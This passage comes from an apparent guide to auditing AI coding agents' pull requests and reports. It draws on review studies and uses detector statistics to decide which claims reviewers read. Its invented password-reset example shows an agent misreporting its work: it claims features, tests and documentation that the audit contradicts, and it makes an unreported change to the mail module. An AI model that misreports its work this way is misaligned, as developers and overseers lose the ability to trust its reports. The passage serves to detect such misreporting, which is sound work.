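Nakashima and colleagues found eight pull requests by agents that were rejected for being too large, and none by people. They list size among the reasons for rejection that apply only to agents, but their sample had just 109 human pull requests. Even if the rate for people were the same 1.5% as for agents, a sample of that size would contain no such case about one time in five.

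The size of a code change may affect what reviewers miss more than what they reject. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that human comments per thousand lines of code fell over time, and interprets this as a sign of reduced attention. Fewer comments could also mean that the code had fewer problems, so the figure doesn't directly measure missed faults.

### Deference and disagreement

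The developers in the interviews admitted to relying on passing tests, but measuring how often this leads them to miss a fault would take an experiment. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study of a similar situation, in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of a language model's review. The model's review drew their attention to the issues it mentioned. They found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. A list of automated findings can therefore influence where people look without helping them find more of the serious problems.

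Reviewers don't always defer to an automated check, though. METR told the maintainers it hired that the patches had passed an automated grader, and they still rejected a large share. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly, so they had a reason to read carefully. A volunteer with forty pull requests waiting has less time and no bonus, and so may defer more.

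Careful reviewers can also disagree with each other. Reviewers approved 68% of the 47 human patches, though maintainers of the same projects had already accepted all of them. Standards may have changed since then, but the verdict would still depend on who reviews the patch and when. In OpenAI's audit, the engineers and the agent-assisted reviewers agreed on the kind of fault in 74% of cases.

Written definitions help reviewers agree. In a study by Ehsani and colleagues, two of the researchers sorted rejected pull requests by reason, and their Cohen's kappa was at first only 0.55. After they discussed their disagreements and refined the categories, kappa for the first 100 pull requests rose to 0.91. This supports writing down an audit's criteria before applying them, though it doesn't show that the final categories are right.

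### What an automatic detector leaves

People can't read everything, so it helps to know how many false claims remain after an automatic check. We can estimate this from FaithDetector's results on 2,356 claims. The calculations below use its published rates but are not Yang and colleagues' own findings.

| | Claims | Unfaithful | Share unfaithful | Claims to read per unfaithful one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
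| Flagged | 463 | 421 | 90.9% | 1.1 |
| Not flagged | 1,893 | 63 | 3.3% | 30 |

Suppose a reviewer picks unflagged claims at random. If the draws are independent and a share $p$ of the claims are unfaithful, the chance of meeting at least one unfaithful claim among $n$ is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

For this to reach 95% with $p = 0.0333$, the sample needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.0333)} \approx 89$$

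An average report in the evaluation has between four and five unflagged claims, so 19 reports contain about 89. The calculation assumes that the reviewer draws individual claims from a large pool. Reading all the claims in 19 reports would be less reliable because false claims tend to cluster in the same reports.

A sample of this size mainly measures how well the detector works. On average, it would contain about three of the 63 missed claims and leave the other 60 in the reports. If the reviewer finds no false claims among the 89, they can be 95% confident only that the share of false claims is below about 3.3%.

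The required sample also grows as agents become more accurate. If only 5% of all claims were unfaithful and the detector's error rates stayed the same, about 0.7% of the unflagged claims would be false, and the reviewer would need a sample of about 430 claims.

### What people should read

A reviewer with limited time should consider both how likely a claim is to be false and how much damage it would do. A flagged claim is about 27 times as likely to be false as an unflagged one (90.9% compared with 3.3%). If both take equally long to check, the unflagged claim deserves to come first only if a mistake in it would be more than 27 times as costly. A claim about who can log in easily passes that threshold when the alternative is a miscounted list of files. This suggests the following rule:

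1. Read every flagged claim.
2. Read every claim that could cause serious harm if it were false, even if the detector didn't flag it. Claims about logins, permissions, payments, deleted data and deployment belong here.
3. Read a random sample of the remaining claims, drawn from many reports, to find out how often the detector fails on the team's own work.

When time is very short, the reviewer can leave flagged claims about trivial matters until after the second step. For a single report with six claims, like the one on password reset, sampling makes no sense, so the reviewer should read every claim.

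Yang and colleagues likewise want detectors to "support review rather than replace it" and leave decisions about deployment and security to a responsible person. They evaluated FaithDetector only on public repositories, so a company that uses it should measure its error rates again on the company's own work.

The rule doesn't cover omissions, so somebody also has to read the original request beside the finished work.

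### The accounts that nobody tested

In the invented example, the request row of the audit table is still open because it requires a complete reset with each account type, and the auditor has used only customer accounts so far.

A reviewer who helped build the application reads the request and asks about staff accounts. The application keeps these in a separate database table, and the agent's code searches only the customer table. The reviewer requests a reset for a staff account. The page displays "If this address has an account, we have sent a link", but no email reaches the local mail server.

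The application gives this reply for every address so that strangers can't find out who has an account, but this also makes the failure look like a success. The 48 tests pass because none of them uses a staff account, and all six of the agent's claims could have been true even if no staff member could reset a password.

A model that had read the whole repository before writing its criteria might also have found the second table. Now that the reviewer has found it, the auditor can add staff accounts to the test script so nobody has to remember them next time.

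### The completed audit

| Row | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Customers can reset a password, but staff receive no email | Contradicted |
| Claim A: form and endpoint added | Both are in the diff | Supported |
| Claim B: README updated | The file is not in the diff | Contradicted |
| Claim C: all 48 tests pass | The agent edited the token code after its last run. The auditor's later run passed | Unsupported |
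| Claim D: links expire after 30 minutes | The server accepted a new password with a token that was 31 minutes old | Contradicted |
| Claim E: endpoint rate-limited | The server accepted 20 requests within a minute | Contradicted |
| Claim F: form accessible | The screen reader did not announce the error for an incomplete address | Contradicted |
| Security | The server refused a used link and a link for another account. Nobody has read the code for security yet | Not checked |
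| Documentation | The instructions omit `RESET_BASE_URL`, so emailed links don't open | Contradicted |
| Accessibility | The screen reader did not announce the same error | Contradicted |
| Unreported change | The mail module now ignores delivery errors, including those for invoices | None, but the developer wants the change removed |

Only one of the six claims is supported. Real reports are usually much better. Yang and colleagues found that about four in five of the claims they could judge were faithful.

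The developer decides not to merge the pull request and sends it back with six repairs:

1. Refuse expired tokens at the endpoint that changes the password.
2. Connect `limitRequests` to the route.
3. Include staff accounts.
4. Make the mail module report delivery errors again.
5. Describe password reset and `RESET_BASE_URL` in the README.
6. Make the error message available to screen readers.

Each verdict applies only to the commit the auditor examined. The repairs will produce a new commit, and the agent may change other things while making them. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they therefore felt they had to review all the code again after every round. An auditor can reduce this work by rerunning every scripted check and using the diff between the two commits to decide which manual checks to repeat. The security reviewer should read the code after the repairs but before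 the merge.

The developer also asks the agent to correct its report, because an agent in a later session might otherwise read that reset links expire and build on it. The corrected report describes the work as it stands before the repairs:

> This report covers the commit I first delivered. Password reset is not ready to merge. I added the reset form and its endpoint, which work for customer accounts but not for staff accounts. I did not update the README, and the installation instructions don't mention `RESET_BASE_URL`, a new setting the feature needs. All 48 tests passed before my last edit to the token code. I did not rerun them, but the auditor did, and they passed on the delivered commit. The page behind a reset link no longer opens after 30 minutes, but the server still accepts a new password with an expired token. I wrote a function that limits requests but did not connect it to the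 route, so the endpoint has no limit. An automatic scan found no accessibility violations on the loaded form, but a screen reader does not announce the error for an incomplete address. I changed the module that sends all of the application's email, so it now ignores delivery errors. A security reviewer still needs to read the code.
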